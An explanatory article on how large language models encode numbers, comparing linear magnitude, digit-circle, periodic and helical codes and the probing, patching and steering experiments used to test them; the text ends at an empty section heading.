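# How language models encode numbers: digits, periodic components and helices, not only magnitude

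## Four ways to write a number as a vector, and how researchers read it

Large language models such as GPT and Llama represent text as vectors, which are ordered lists of thousands of values. A number in the text, such as 375, becomes a vector like any other word, and everything the model later does with the number, such as adding, comparing or copying it, starts from that vector. Researchers who study how models encode numbers ask what changes in the vector when 375 becomes 376 or 475, and which of those changes the model uses. This work is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the inner workings of trained networks.

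Researchers have proposed four main codes for numbers. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) reports that a number's approximate size can be read from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B as a position on a line. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports a separate circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 and Mistral. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports periodic components in GPT-2-XL that repeat every few numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a helix in GPT-J, which combines such components with a line. These codes can coexist, since an activation in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, enough room for several.

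### Tokens, activations and logits

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary, before a language model processes it. Models differ in how their tokenizers split numbers. Llama 3 has one token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so it receives "375" as a single token. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so it receives 3, 7 and 5 in turn. Older tokenizers built their vocabulary from the strings that appeared most often, so they covered numbers inconsistently. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example of a vocabulary with a token for 710 but none for 711.

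GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and *IGC* (2025) documents the same rule for Llama 3.1 8B. The number 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, so the last token holds only the units, whereas in a nine-digit number the last token holds hundreds, tens and units. Singh and Strouse forced GPT-3.5 to cut from the right by adding commas (8,302,080), and its accuracy on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators worked about as well as commas, which suggests that the change in grouping caused the improvement.

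Most studies of number encoding avoid the problem by using only numbers that fit in one token, which explains some odd-looking ranges, such as 0 to 361 for GPT-J, 0 to 520 for GPT-2-XL and 0 to 557 for Pythia-6.9B. When a number spans several tokens, Levy and Geva read the vector at its last token, because by then the model has had a chance to combine the earlier digits.

The model looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes something from the token's own vector. In symbols, with h for the vector and l for the layer:

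h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. When asked for 15 plus 93, a model that can add gives its highest logit to 108.

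### 375 in four codes

A linear magnitude code, the simplest of the four, represents a number by its position along one direction in activation space, so 375 is at coordinate 375. The coordinate may instead follow the number's logarithm. Zhu and colleagues fitted log₂, which puts 375 at about 8.55. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) recounts the continuing dispute over whether the value or its logarithm describes models better.

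A digit code breaks 375 into 3, 7 and 5 and gives each digit its own part of the activation. Levy and Geva place a digit t on a circle at the point (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)), so consecutive digits are 36 degrees apart. The hundreds digit 3 is at 108 degrees, the tens digit 7 at 252 and the units digit 5 at 180. Each digit's circle takes two coordinates, so the whole number takes six.

A periodic component also uses a circle, but the position on it depends on the whole number n. For a period T, the two coordinates are cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), a pair that papers usually call a Fourier feature. The angle depends only on the remainder when n is divided by T, so all numbers with the same remainder (a residue class mod T) land on the same point. For example, 375 is odd, so it sits at 180 degrees on the T = 2 circle. It is divisible by 5, so it sits at 0 degrees on the T = 5 circle. For T = 10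 the remainder is 5, which is half a turn, or 180 degrees, and for T = 100 it is 75, which is three quarters of a turn, or 270 degrees.

A generalized helix keeps those circles and adds a line. With one circle, this gives an ordinary spiral, and with four, all the circles share the same line. Kantamneni and Tegmark write the activation as a fixed matrix times a list of nine values: the number itself, then a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. For 375 the list is 375, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1. This example goes beyond their result, because they fitted the helix only to the numbers 0 to 99, and GPT-J has no single token for 375. GPT-J's activations also jump abruptly at 100 along their strongest direction of variation, which the researchers took as a sign that three-digit numbers are represented differently.

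| Code | 375 | 376 | 475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 375 | 376 | 475 |
| Digits (hundreds, tens, units) | 108°, 252°, 180° | 108°, 252°, 216° | 144°, 252°, 180° |
| Periodic components (T = 2, 5, 10, 100) | 180°, 0°, 180°, 270° | 0°, 72°, 216°, 273.6° | 180°, 0°, 180°, 270° |
| Helix | 375 and the four periodic angles | 376 and the four periodic angles | 475 and the four periodic angles |

The four periodic angles are the same for 375 and 475, because a step of 100 is a whole number of turns on each circle. Together, the angles determine only the last two digits. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) lists the periods found in earlier work as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these divide 100, so adding more of them would not help. The hundreds digit has to come from the line or from a wave with a longer period. For example, a component with T = 1,000 would put 375 at 135 degrees and 475 at 171.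 The numbers 0 to 99 can be told apart without a hundreds digit, but their sums run up to 198. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the effect of GPT-J's neurons on the logits often has a period of 200, and they suggest that this wave may separate answers below 100 from answers above it.

The digit code and the periodic code match exactly only for the units digit. The units-digit circle is the same as the T = 10 circle, because 375 makes 37 full turns and only the remaining 5 sets the angle. The codes differ for the tens. The tens-digit circle stays at 252 degrees from 370 to 379 and jumps to 288 at 380. The T = 100 circle is also at 252 degrees for 370, but it turns 3.6 degrees with every unit, reaching 270 at 375, 284.4 at 379 and 288 at 380. From 379 to 380, a digit code therefore moves 36 degrees on both the tens and units circles, while the T = 100 circle turns only 3.6 degrees.

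### Why a line is hard to read exactly

Activations are noisy because the same vector also carries information about the rest of the sentence, and because each layer's computation is approximate. Exact arithmetic therefore depends on how far the point representing a number can drift before it is mistaken for a different number.

If the numbers 0 to 999 are evenly spaced on a line of length L, neighbours are L/999, or about 0.001 L, apart, and a drift of half that is enough to turn 375 into 376. When the ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle of diameter L, neighbouring digits are L × sin(18°), or about 0.31 L, apart, which is roughly 300 times farther. A logarithmic line of length L holding the numbers 1 to 999 puts large numbers even closer together than the evenly spaced line does, with only about 0.0004 L between 375 and 376.

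The comparison slightly favours the circle, which uses two coordinates and gives only the last digit. But several coarse readings can combine into an exact one. The T = 10 circle shows that the number ends in 5. The T = 100 circle then only has to distinguish 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, which lie 36 degrees apart, again 0.31 L on a circle of diameter L. This gives 75. The line then only has to distinguish 75, 175, 275 and so on, which are about 0.1 L apart, a hundred times the spacing it would have to resolve alone. The short periods provide a further check on the units digit, because a number that is odd and divisible by 5 must end in 5. Odd and even numbers are L apart on the T = 2 circle, and neighbours on the T = 5 circle are 0.59 L apart.

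A single long wave has nearly the same weakness as a line, because on a T = 1,000 circle of diameter L, neighbours are only about 0.003 L apart. Zhou and colleagues make this point about the logits of GPT-2-XL, where the longest wave has a period of 520. For the sum 15 + 93, that wave cannot peak exactly at 108, but it raises the scores of all the numbers near 108, and the short waves then distinguish 108 from its neighbours.

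Levy and Geva point out that a 1% error turns 120 into about 121 if the model stores the value, whereas a 1% error in any single digit of 120 leaves that digit readable. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested addition on a line using GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99. They fitted the line to the first 50 principal components (the directions of greatest variation), with an R² of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They then added numbers by adding their positions on the line and taking the nearest number as the answer. For sums up to 100, this got fewer than 20% right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%. Even with an R² of 0.997, the typical error over 0 to 99 is about one and a half numbers, and an error of more than half a number gives the wrong answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the test preliminary. It is good evidence that GPT-J's line is too imprecise for exact addition, but it doesn't show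 whether training favours circles because they resist noise.

### Probes, and two meanings of "linear"

Researchers usually find out what an activation encodes by training a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from the activation alone. They collect activations for many numbers, fit the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts log₂ of the number as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Levy and Geva's circular probe is a two-row matrix that maps the activation to two coordinates. It is trained to place them near the digit's point on the clock face, and their angle gives the digit. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained a classifier to predict a number's remainder mod T, also from weighted sums of the entries.

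All three probes apply a linear map to the activation, but they test for very different things. "Linear" has two senses in this literature, and papers do not always specify which one applies.

A code is linear in a number's value, in one sense of the term, if each step from n to n + 1 moves the activation by the same amount in the same direction, as on a ruler. A digit circle is not linear in this sense, because moving along it takes a rotation and no single vector works for every digit. For example, adding the vector from 0 to 1 to the point for 5 gives a point closest to 4, not 6, because the digits run in the opposite direction on the far side of the circle.

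In the other sense, a quantity is linear if a linear map can read it from the activation. Cosine and sine codes are linear in this sense. Although cos(2πn/10) is a curve when plotted against n, its value can be a coordinate of the activation, and a weighted sum can recover it. Linear scores are also enough to choose a digit. The score for "this digit is 7" can be the cosine coordinate times cos(252°) plus the sine coordinate times sin(252°), and the chosen digit is the one with the highest score.

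*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which found circles for days of the week and months of the year, describes such a circle as linear in that it lies in a flat subspace of few dimensions, but non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Researchers still disagree over the label. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count the number helix as a counterexample to the strong form of that hypothesis, which holds that networks represent every feature as a single direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) allows linear features to have several dimensions, so circles can count as linear. One study may therefore call numbers linear and another call them non-linear, and both may be right about the same activation.

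A high probe score on the tens digit also does not show whether the model stores a digit or a wave. Suppose an activation held no digit circle for the tens, only a clean T = 100 wave. A circular probe trained on the tens digit would still work. It could rotate the wave back by 16.2 degrees, the angle from the start of each ten-number stretch to its middle. Every number would then be within 16.2 degrees of the mark for its own tens digit, and the next digit takes over only at 18 degrees. The margin is just 1.8 degrees at numbers such as 379 and 380, so noise would cause mistakes there first.

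Researchers look for waves directly by computing a spectrum. They line up the embeddings or activations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, treat each vector entry as a signal over the numbers, and use a Fourier transform to measure how strong each period is. A peak at T = 10 means that something in the vectors repeats every ten numbers, but a probe may still be unable to read the last digit. Fu and colleagues trained a network whose peak was larger than a comparison model's, yet a probe on it scored no better than chance.

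### Patching, ablation and steering

An activation can hold a quantity that the model never uses, and even a perfectly accurate probe can't show whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 2016 to 2019 as a period when probing found many kinds of information in activations, and it urges care about what the presence of that information proves. To find out what the model uses, researchers change the activation and observe the output.

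Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for the sum of 5678 and 1234, and it correctly answered 6912. They ran it again with 9999 in place of 5678 and saved the activations. Then they returned to the original question and, at layer 8, swapped in the saved activation for the token 6. The model answered 7212, the correct sum for 5978 and 1234, so the patch had changed only that digit. Similarly, patching the third digit of 1234 with its counterpart from 9999 has the effect of changing 1234 into 1294, not 9994, which shows that the model's sum depends on the digit. A probe alone would have suggested that it depends on the value of the number so far, because the probe reads roughly 123 at that token.

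Patching can also test a theory of how a model encodes numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark start with a prompt a + b and a second prompt with a different first number. While the model runs on the second prompt, they replace the activation for that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for a. They measure the logit difference, which is the logit for the answer to a + b with the patch minus the logit without it. If this difference is about as large as it is with the real activation for a, the approximation has kept what the model needs for the sum.

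Ablation removes part of an activation to see which ability the model loses. Zhou and colleagues remove a set of frequencies by replacing an activation with the nearest vector that has no component at those frequencies. If the model relies on the low frequencies, removing them should make it get the rough size of an answer wrong, whereas removing high frequencies it relies on should leave the size about right but make the exact number wrong. A drop in accuracy shows that the model relied on the removed part, unless the edit also damaged something else. To check for this, researchers compare the result with the effect of removing the whole activation or a different part of it.

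Steering edits an activation along chosen directions to move the output to a predicted value. In the best-known case, which doesn't involve numbers, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its normal maximum, after which the model described itself as the bridge (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). For a number on a line, steering means adding a multiple of the line's direction, and Zhu and colleagues used this to push Mistral 7B towards larger answers. For a digit on a circle, steering means rotating its position. Levy and Geva reverse the sign of both coordinates, a half turn that adds 5 to the digit, with 10 wrapping round to 0. Applied to the tens digit of 375, the edit should turn 7 into 2 and the number into 325.

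The edit gave exactly the predicted number in only a minority of cases. These matches are strong evidence, because a random change would almost never produce 325. The misses are harder to interpret, because the model may keep a second copy of the digit in another form, or may have already copied the digit to another token before the edited layer.

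## Linear probes for a number's size

Zhu and colleagues based their argument that models encode a number's size linearly on 9,000 addition questions, such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?" The two numbers in each question had the same length, from 2 to 10 digits, with 1,000 questions for each length. The researchers ran the questions through LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B and saved the activations at every layer. These models receive a number one digit at a time, so the researchers probed each number at its last digit. They probed the model's answer at the last token of the question, just before the model starts to respond.

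Their probe was a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. An activation in Mistral 7B has 4,096 entries and the probe had only 7,200 training examples, so without a penalty the fit could exploit chance patterns. For an activation h and a number x, the regression finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (log₂ x − w·h − b)² + 0.1 |w|²

The probe's target is the logarithm of the number because the numbers run from 10 to almost 10 billion, and the largest ones would dominate a regression on the raw values.

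The correlation between predicted and true logarithms was very high at every layer, and so was R², the share of the variance that the probe explains. Both dropped slightly in the late layers. But the probe's approximate accuracy, the share of its predictions that fell within 1% of the true number, stayed below 50% at every layer of all three models. Even this is a loose test, since for 375 it accepts any whole number from 372 to 378.

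Zhu and colleagues offered two explanations for the gap. The models might use a stronger, non-linear code that a linear probe can't decode, or they might simply encode numbers imprecisely. Later probes built from sine waves recovered exact numbers, which favours the first explanation.

The researchers also trained two-layer probes with 256 hidden units, which could have picked up a nonlinear code. These did no better than the linear probes, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that models encode number values linearly or nearly so. The comparison shows only that a linear probe is enough to read a number's rough size, because both kinds of probe minimise squared error on the log₂ scale, where the last digits barely affect the target. Changing 375 to 376 moves the target by 0.004, and adding 1 to a ten-digit number moves it by about a billionth at most. Training therefore does almost nothing to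 make a two-layer probe pick up the last digits, even if the activation encodes them clearly, so the result leaves open what else the activation contains.

### Length alone gives an R² of 0.99

The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dataset mixes numbers of very different lengths. A predictor given only the number of digits could guess the average logarithm for that length, which for three-digit numbers is the logarithm of about 475. This predictor's R² is the variance of the logarithms between lengths divided by their total variance.

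The nine lengths from 2 to 10 are equally common, so the variance of the length is (9² − 1)/12 = 6.67. Each extra digit adds log₂ 10 = 3.32 to the logarithm, so the variance between lengths is

6.67 × 3.32² = 73.6

Within one length, a number equals a power of ten times some u between 1 and 10. If the numbers are uniform, so is u, and the variance of log₂ u is 0.72. This is the part that the length leaves unexplained. The predictor therefore gets

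R² = 73.6 / (73.6 + 0.72) = 0.990

and a correlation of 0.995, the square root of R². Yet its typical error is a factor of about 1.8, and only about 1% of its guesses land within 1% of the true number.

The calculation assumes uniformly distributed numbers, which Appendix A of Zhu and colleagues' paper mostly supports. For numbers of up to four digits, they listed every possible pair and sampled 1,000 of them, which is uniform sampling. For longer numbers, they say they sampled both numbers randomly but don't name a distribution. This usually means uniform sampling. If they had instead spread the longer numbers evenly on a logarithmic scale, the variance within a length would be 0.92, but a predictor that used only length would still get an R² of about 0.988.

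The same calculation works for a predictor that also sees the leading digits.

| What the predictor sees | R² on the log₂ scale | Guesses within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.990 | about 1% |
| Length and first digit | 0.9998 | about 11% |
| Length and first two digits | 0.999998 | more than 80% |

These predictors have nearly the same R² but clearly different approximate accuracy. The probes stayed below 50%, so none matched a predictor given the number's length and first two digits.

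Length is also easy for these models to encode, since each digit is a token. At the earliest layer of LLaMA-2 7B, the probe's predictions were nearly the same for numbers of the same length, as they would be if based on length alone. By layer 10 the predictions were close to the true values, but at layer 30 they were noisy again. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that a model first estimates a number's size from its length and then refines the estimate.

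A control experiment in their Appendix G shows that the activations carry information about a number's size beyond its length in digits. For each question, the researchers generated a random number with as many digits as the two real ones and trained a probe to predict it. That probe could learn only the length, and its errors were consistently larger than those of the probes for the real numbers.

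Another of their tests used only eight-digit numbers, so differences in length couldn't inflate the score. At each digit, the researchers probed for the value of the number up to that point, for example 123 at the third digit of 12345678. The probe could read this value at every position. R² stayed steady as digits accumulated, but approximate accuracy fell significantly. Even with length fixed, R² mostly reflects the start of the number, because the first digit alone gives an R² of about 0.98 for uniformly distributed numbers of the same length.

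A linear probe can also read a number's size from an activation that doesn't store size directly. It could estimate the number's logarithm by combining separate signals for its length and its leading digits.

### What happened when Zhu and colleagues changed the activations

The swap that changed the answer to 5678 + 1234 from 6912 to 7212 was one of four that Zhu and colleagues made, one for each digit of 5678. They made all four at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, which answers most four-digit sums correctly.

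| Digit replaced | Answer | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 0 |
| 5 → 9 | 10912 | +4000 |
| 6 → 9 | 7212 | +300 |
| 7 → 9 | 6932 | +20 |
| 8 → 9 | 6913 | +1 |

The last row is the most informative because a probe at the final digit reads the whole number. If Mistral 7B used that value, the patch would have raised the sum by 4,321, but it raised the sum by only 1, the change in the units digit. Each of the other patches also changed only its own digit's contribution to the sum.

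This hints at digit coding, although the paper argues for a linear representation. The evidence is limited because the table covers a single question and Mistral 7B receives digits as separate tokens, which makes them easy to keep apart. Zhu and colleagues also found that patching the last digit in early layers had a larger effect than they expected, and they could not explain why. Levy and Geva later argued for digit codes partly because of a related pattern in models' mistakes, which scatter across the digits of an answer instead of clustering around its value.

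Probes could recover a number's value at any later token in the question, including ordinary words, but patching those words had almost no effect on the answer. Patching changed the answer mainly at the digits, up to about layer 14, and at the last token of the question, after about layer 20. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model holds the value at most positions without using it in the sum.

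A steering experiment tested the line more directly. The researchers took the probe for the model's answer, scaled its weight vector to length 1, and added twice that vector to the activation at six consecutive layers while Mistral 7B wrote its answer. The best choice, layers 14 to 19, produced a larger answer on 73% of 1,000 questions, far more often than a baseline that added a scaled copy of the activation itself. Subtracting the vector made answers smaller, with a similar pattern across layers, so it is unlikely that the edit merely damaged the model.

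However, any increase counted as a success, whether the answer rose by 1 or doubled. For 2936 + 3519, the model normally answers 6455, and after the edit it answered 12515. The criterion doesn't test whether a push of a given length along the direction moves the answer by a given amount.

In an appendix, the researchers calculated the exact vector that, when added to the activation, should move the probe's reading from the original answer to a chosen new one. When they added it, the model still gave the original answer. They suggest that adding a vector may take the activation out of the region where valid numbers lie, and that a precise edit might need to rotate it instead. The edit's effect also depended heavily on the layer, turning the answer into gibberish at layers 0 to 5 and changing nothing at layers 25 to 30.

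Together, the edits are evidence that a direction in the middle layers influences roughly how large the answer is. They don't show that Mistral 7B adds numbers by their positions on a line. A rough size may still be useful for checking the answer. When Zhu and colleagues added the probes' estimates of the two inputs, the result was rarely exact, but it stayed close to the true sum when the models' own answers were far off.

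### Size in word embeddings

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, probed for a number's size in several kinds of embedding that predate today's chatbots. GloVe and word2vec assign one fixed vector to each word, based on the words that appear near it. ELMo builds its vectors from characters, and BERT from pieces of words. The researchers trained probes on 80% of the integers in a range and tested them on the rest.

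Wallace and colleagues trained a linear regression on GloVe vectors to predict the numbers from 0 to 999. Its typical error was 23, against 275 for random vectors. A three-layer network reduced GloVe's error to about 14. With BERT, the errors were 64 for the linear regression and 29 for the network. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra layers did not help. The choice of target may explain part of the difference. Wallace and colleagues predicted the raw value, so a network could correct for a compressed scale, whereas Zhu and colleagues predicted its logarithm.

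GloVe and word2vec provide the clearest evidence that models learn a number's size from text. Both methods treat 375 as a single word and have no access to its digits or length, so if a probe can recover its size, that information must come from the words that appear around 375 in sentences.

Wallace and colleagues also tested a character network with random, untrained weights. A probe on its outputs predicted numbers up to 999 with an error of about 10, better than GloVe. The network had learned nothing about size, but its outputs preserved the characters in a form that let the probe work out the value. A good probe score on a model that takes digits as input may therefore reflect the digits and the probe's training, and the same concern applies to LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

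After training on numbers from −500 to 500, the probes also gave poor predictions for larger numbers, up to 2,000. With word2vec the predictions fell as the numbers rose, and with BERT they mostly stayed near the largest training value. A probe that had found a true number line should have extrapolated correctly, but neural probes often extrapolate badly whatever their input, so the failure doesn't rule out such a line. It does show that a good fit in one range is weak evidence of accuracy beyond it.

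### Is the line logarithmic?

Zhu and colleagues fitted only log₂, so their results do not show whether models space numbers evenly by value or by logarithm. When people estimate quantities, they seem to use a scale closer to logarithmic than linear, with neighbouring small numbers farther apart than neighbouring large ones. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for the same spacing in six language models.

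They gave each model a prompt that copies numbers, such as "12=12, 1005=1005, 97=", and took the activation at the last equals sign. They then found the direction along which the activations varied most and checked how far apart it placed numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Their index β measures the factor by which these gaps grow with each tenfold increase in the number. If the numbers were evenly spaced, β would be 10, because the step from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the step from 10 to 100. β would be 1 on a logarithmic scale, where these steps are equal.

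Five of the six models kept the numbers in nearly the right order. Mistral 7B had a β of 1.05, almost exactly logarithmic, while LLaMA-2 7B (0.83), GPT-2 Large (0.58) and Pythia 2.8B (0.54) compressed large numbers more than a logarithmic scale does. The highest value, 1.33 for a small Llama 3.2 model, was still far below 10. In the sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between position and size was only 0.41, so its β means little.

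AlQuabeh and colleagues also used a supervised method that finds the direction that best predicts the raw number. This gave much higher values of β, up to about 15 for Mistral 7B, though with a large margin of error. They attribute this to the probe stretching the scale to fit the raw values it was trained on, which can make compressed spacing look even. The choice of training target therefore affects the spacing a probe finds.

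Length is a problem here too. The number of digits grows roughly with the logarithm of the number, so a model that encoded only length would also appear to have a logarithmic number line. As a control, the researchers replaced the numbers with random letter strings of matching lengths. Numbers lined up along one direction more strongly than letters, and in LLaMA-2 and GPT-2 Large their order was much clearer. But in Pythia and Mistral the letter strings also lined up by length, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and Pythia's letters had almost the same β as its numbers, 0.53 against 0.54. In these two models, part of the apparent number line could come from length.

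*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* compares the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the layers of Llama 3 8B where logarithmic spacing was strongest, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while differences between their values explained 14% to 32%. Almost all of these numbers are single tokens in Llama 3, so their length in tokens can't produce the pattern. After accounting for the number of digits, log size explained 55% to 63% of the variation, and digit count explained 8% to 15%. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B also showed logarithmic spacing.

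The study concludes that the spacing is logarithmic, and the evidence for this is good for overall distances between numbers. It is less informative about other codes. The plan was to search for periodic components only if the logarithmic fit was poor, and it was never poor enough. The sample would have made the search hard anyway, because 16 of the 26 numbers are multiples of ten, which all share one point on a T = 10 circle. The paper also describes a conflict with a finding, attributed to Zhu and colleagues, that a linear target worked better than a logarithmic one, but they did not make that comparison.

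One possible cause of the compression is the frequency of numbers in text. The study found that small integers are far more common than large ones in 500,000 web documents, with frequencies roughly following a power law. Theories of efficient coding predict logarithmic spacing under these conditions, because an efficient code gives more room to the values that occur most. The evidence is correlational, since the study did not change the frequencies and retrain a model.

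### Tasks where size affects the answer

Edits along a size direction have changed the quantities that models recall and which of two numbers they choose as the larger. On addition problems, the edits have pushed answers up or down without controlling the exact result.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied recalled numbers, which don't appear in the prompt. They asked Llama 2 questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and "What is the population of Zittau?" They then searched the activations at the name's last token for directions that predict the model's answer. For birth years, seven directions together gave an R² of 0.91 in Llama 2 13B. Digit length can't explain this score, because nearly all the years have four digits.

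They then added multiples of each direction to the activations. Llama 2 13B normally answers 1902 for Popper, and increasingly strong pushes along one direction changed the answer to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and 2012. Across 100 people whom the researchers had not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between the push and the stated year averaged 0.84. The correlations were similar for elevation (0.88) and the start of a person's career (0.90), while longitude (0.55) and population (0.65) were harder to control.

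Heinzerling and Inui call these representations monotonic because larger pushes tend to give larger answers, though the increase per step varies. The model's answer for Zittau's population jumped from 40,000 to 10 million after the first upward step and later stuck at 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. These jumps may come from numbers that appear often in the training text. They also make the effect less regular than the smooth birth-year example suggests.

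The edits also changed other properties. Pushing along the birth-year direction changed the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since people born later tend to die later. But in Llama 2 7B the average effect on other properties (0.53) was almost as large as the effect on the intended one (0.65), which suggests a shared direction for "larger" or "smaller". In the 13B model the gap was wider, 0.58 against 0.85. Whether or not properties share a direction, the experiments show that editing along a size direction can change a recalled fact.

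Heinzerling and Inui left open whether models use the same directions to compare two people or places, for example to decide who was born earlier. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), which they co-wrote, reports a linear subspace that affects the model's output in such comparisons. The paper does not explain how the model then compares the two values.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced that step for plain numbers. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts of the form "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" and looked for directions whose values they could swap between runs to change the answer. They found the following sequence:

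1. By layer 13, the model encodes the size of each number along a single direction at that number's token.
2. One attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the token of the second, where it lies along a different direction, almost at right angles to the second number's. The activation now contains the sum v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are the directions, and f₁ and f₂ are the scales on which the model places them.
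3. A few neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into an overall one.
4. A single direction after layer 15 records which of the two numbers is larger.

The model represents the two numbers in a single plane, and a straight line across it separates cases where the first number is larger from cases where the second is. Moving the activation around this plane changed the model's choice in the predicted way. Patching the plane had much less effect when the researchers held twelve of the neurons fixed, which links the plane to the parts of the model that carry out the comparison.

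The patches transferred the position of the larger number rather than the number itself. In the paper's example, a patch from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10 makes the model answer 3. The model now treats the first number as the larger one, but still copies the number in that position. This fits an account in which the model needs only a rough size to choose a position, then copies the exact digits from the prompt.

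Qwen's activations for these numbers also lay on a curve, yet patching along one straight direction was enough. Hindupur and colleagues take this as evidence that a curved representation and a linear computation can coexist. Their scales f₁ and f₂ need not be evenly spaced, so equal steps along the direction need not correspond to equal differences in number.

The choice of test numbers limits what the experiment can show about size. The two numbers always had different first digits, because Qwen writes one digit at a time and the researchers needed the first token to reveal its choice. For two-digit numbers, the tens digit alone then determines which is larger, so a direction that tracked only the tens digit could pass the same tests as one that tracked the full value. Hindupur and colleagues also note that their edits show which directions are sufficient to change the answer, not that the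 model needs them.

The effect is weaker in comparisons that aren't between two numerals. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, the prompts ask, for example, whether "three dozen" is more than "twenty-eight". Shifting Llama 3 8B's activations along its size direction at layer 5 moved the probability of its answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as random directions did. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was strongest, the shift had barely more effect than a random one. With 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, the probe that supplied the direction had an R² of 1.0 at every layer, so the score couldn't help choose a layer or confirm that the direction was right.

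Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found an even larger gap between what a probe reads from a model and what the model does. They asked several small open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A single linear projection recovered the numbers with a relative error of about 2.3% in simple synthetic text and 19% in scientific papers. Yet the models ranked the same pairs correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Adding the probe's error to the training objective improved the models' accuracy by 3.22%, so better size information helped a little.

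Comparing quantities with units, such as 3 kilometres and 500 metres, by size would require a common scale. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested whether models build one. The researchers looked for subspaces that hold the difference between the two numbers, the difference between the two units, and the overall size of each quantity. Editing the number and unit differences affected the models' choices more strongly than editing overall size. In these comparisons, the models seem to weigh the numbers and the units separately instead of putting both quantities on a common scale.

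## Probes for each decimal digit in Llama 3 and Mistral

Levy and Geva started from models' arithmetic mistakes. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals between 0 and 1,000, which the model writes as single tokens. Most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and it was often not the units digit. For example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

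Most of Llama 3's errors were multiples of 10, a pattern that noise on a number line would not produce. If a model placed the total on a line with some noise and wrote down the nearest whole number, small misses would be more common than large ones. A miss of 10 would be rarer than a miss of any amount from 1 to 9, a miss of 20 rarer than one of 11 to 19, and so on. Multiples of 10 could then make up at most a tenth of the errors, however strong the noise. GPT-4o also missed mostly by multiples of 10 on sums of 15 numbers, and with longer numbers it missed by multiples of 100 and 1,000 too.

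The researchers also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers is larger, using pairs from 0 to 999 that differ in only one digit. There are about 4,500 such pairs for each digit. The model chose correctly for 94% of the pairs that differed in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. It did worst on the hundreds, which is not what we would expect if it represented numbers as points on a line. Noise should then cause many mistakes on neighbours such as 171 and 172, and almost none on numbers as far apart as 171 and 871.

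These errors are evidence against a model that works only with positions on a line, but they are also consistent with codes other than separate digits. Numbers that differ by 10 fall at the same points on the circles for T = 2, 5 and 10. A model that relied on those circles and got the rough size wrong would therefore miss by multiples of 10, as GPT-J and GPT-4 often do. A wrong carry into the tens column also produces an error that is a multiple of 10, even if the model reads every digit correctly.

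### The circular probe in different bases

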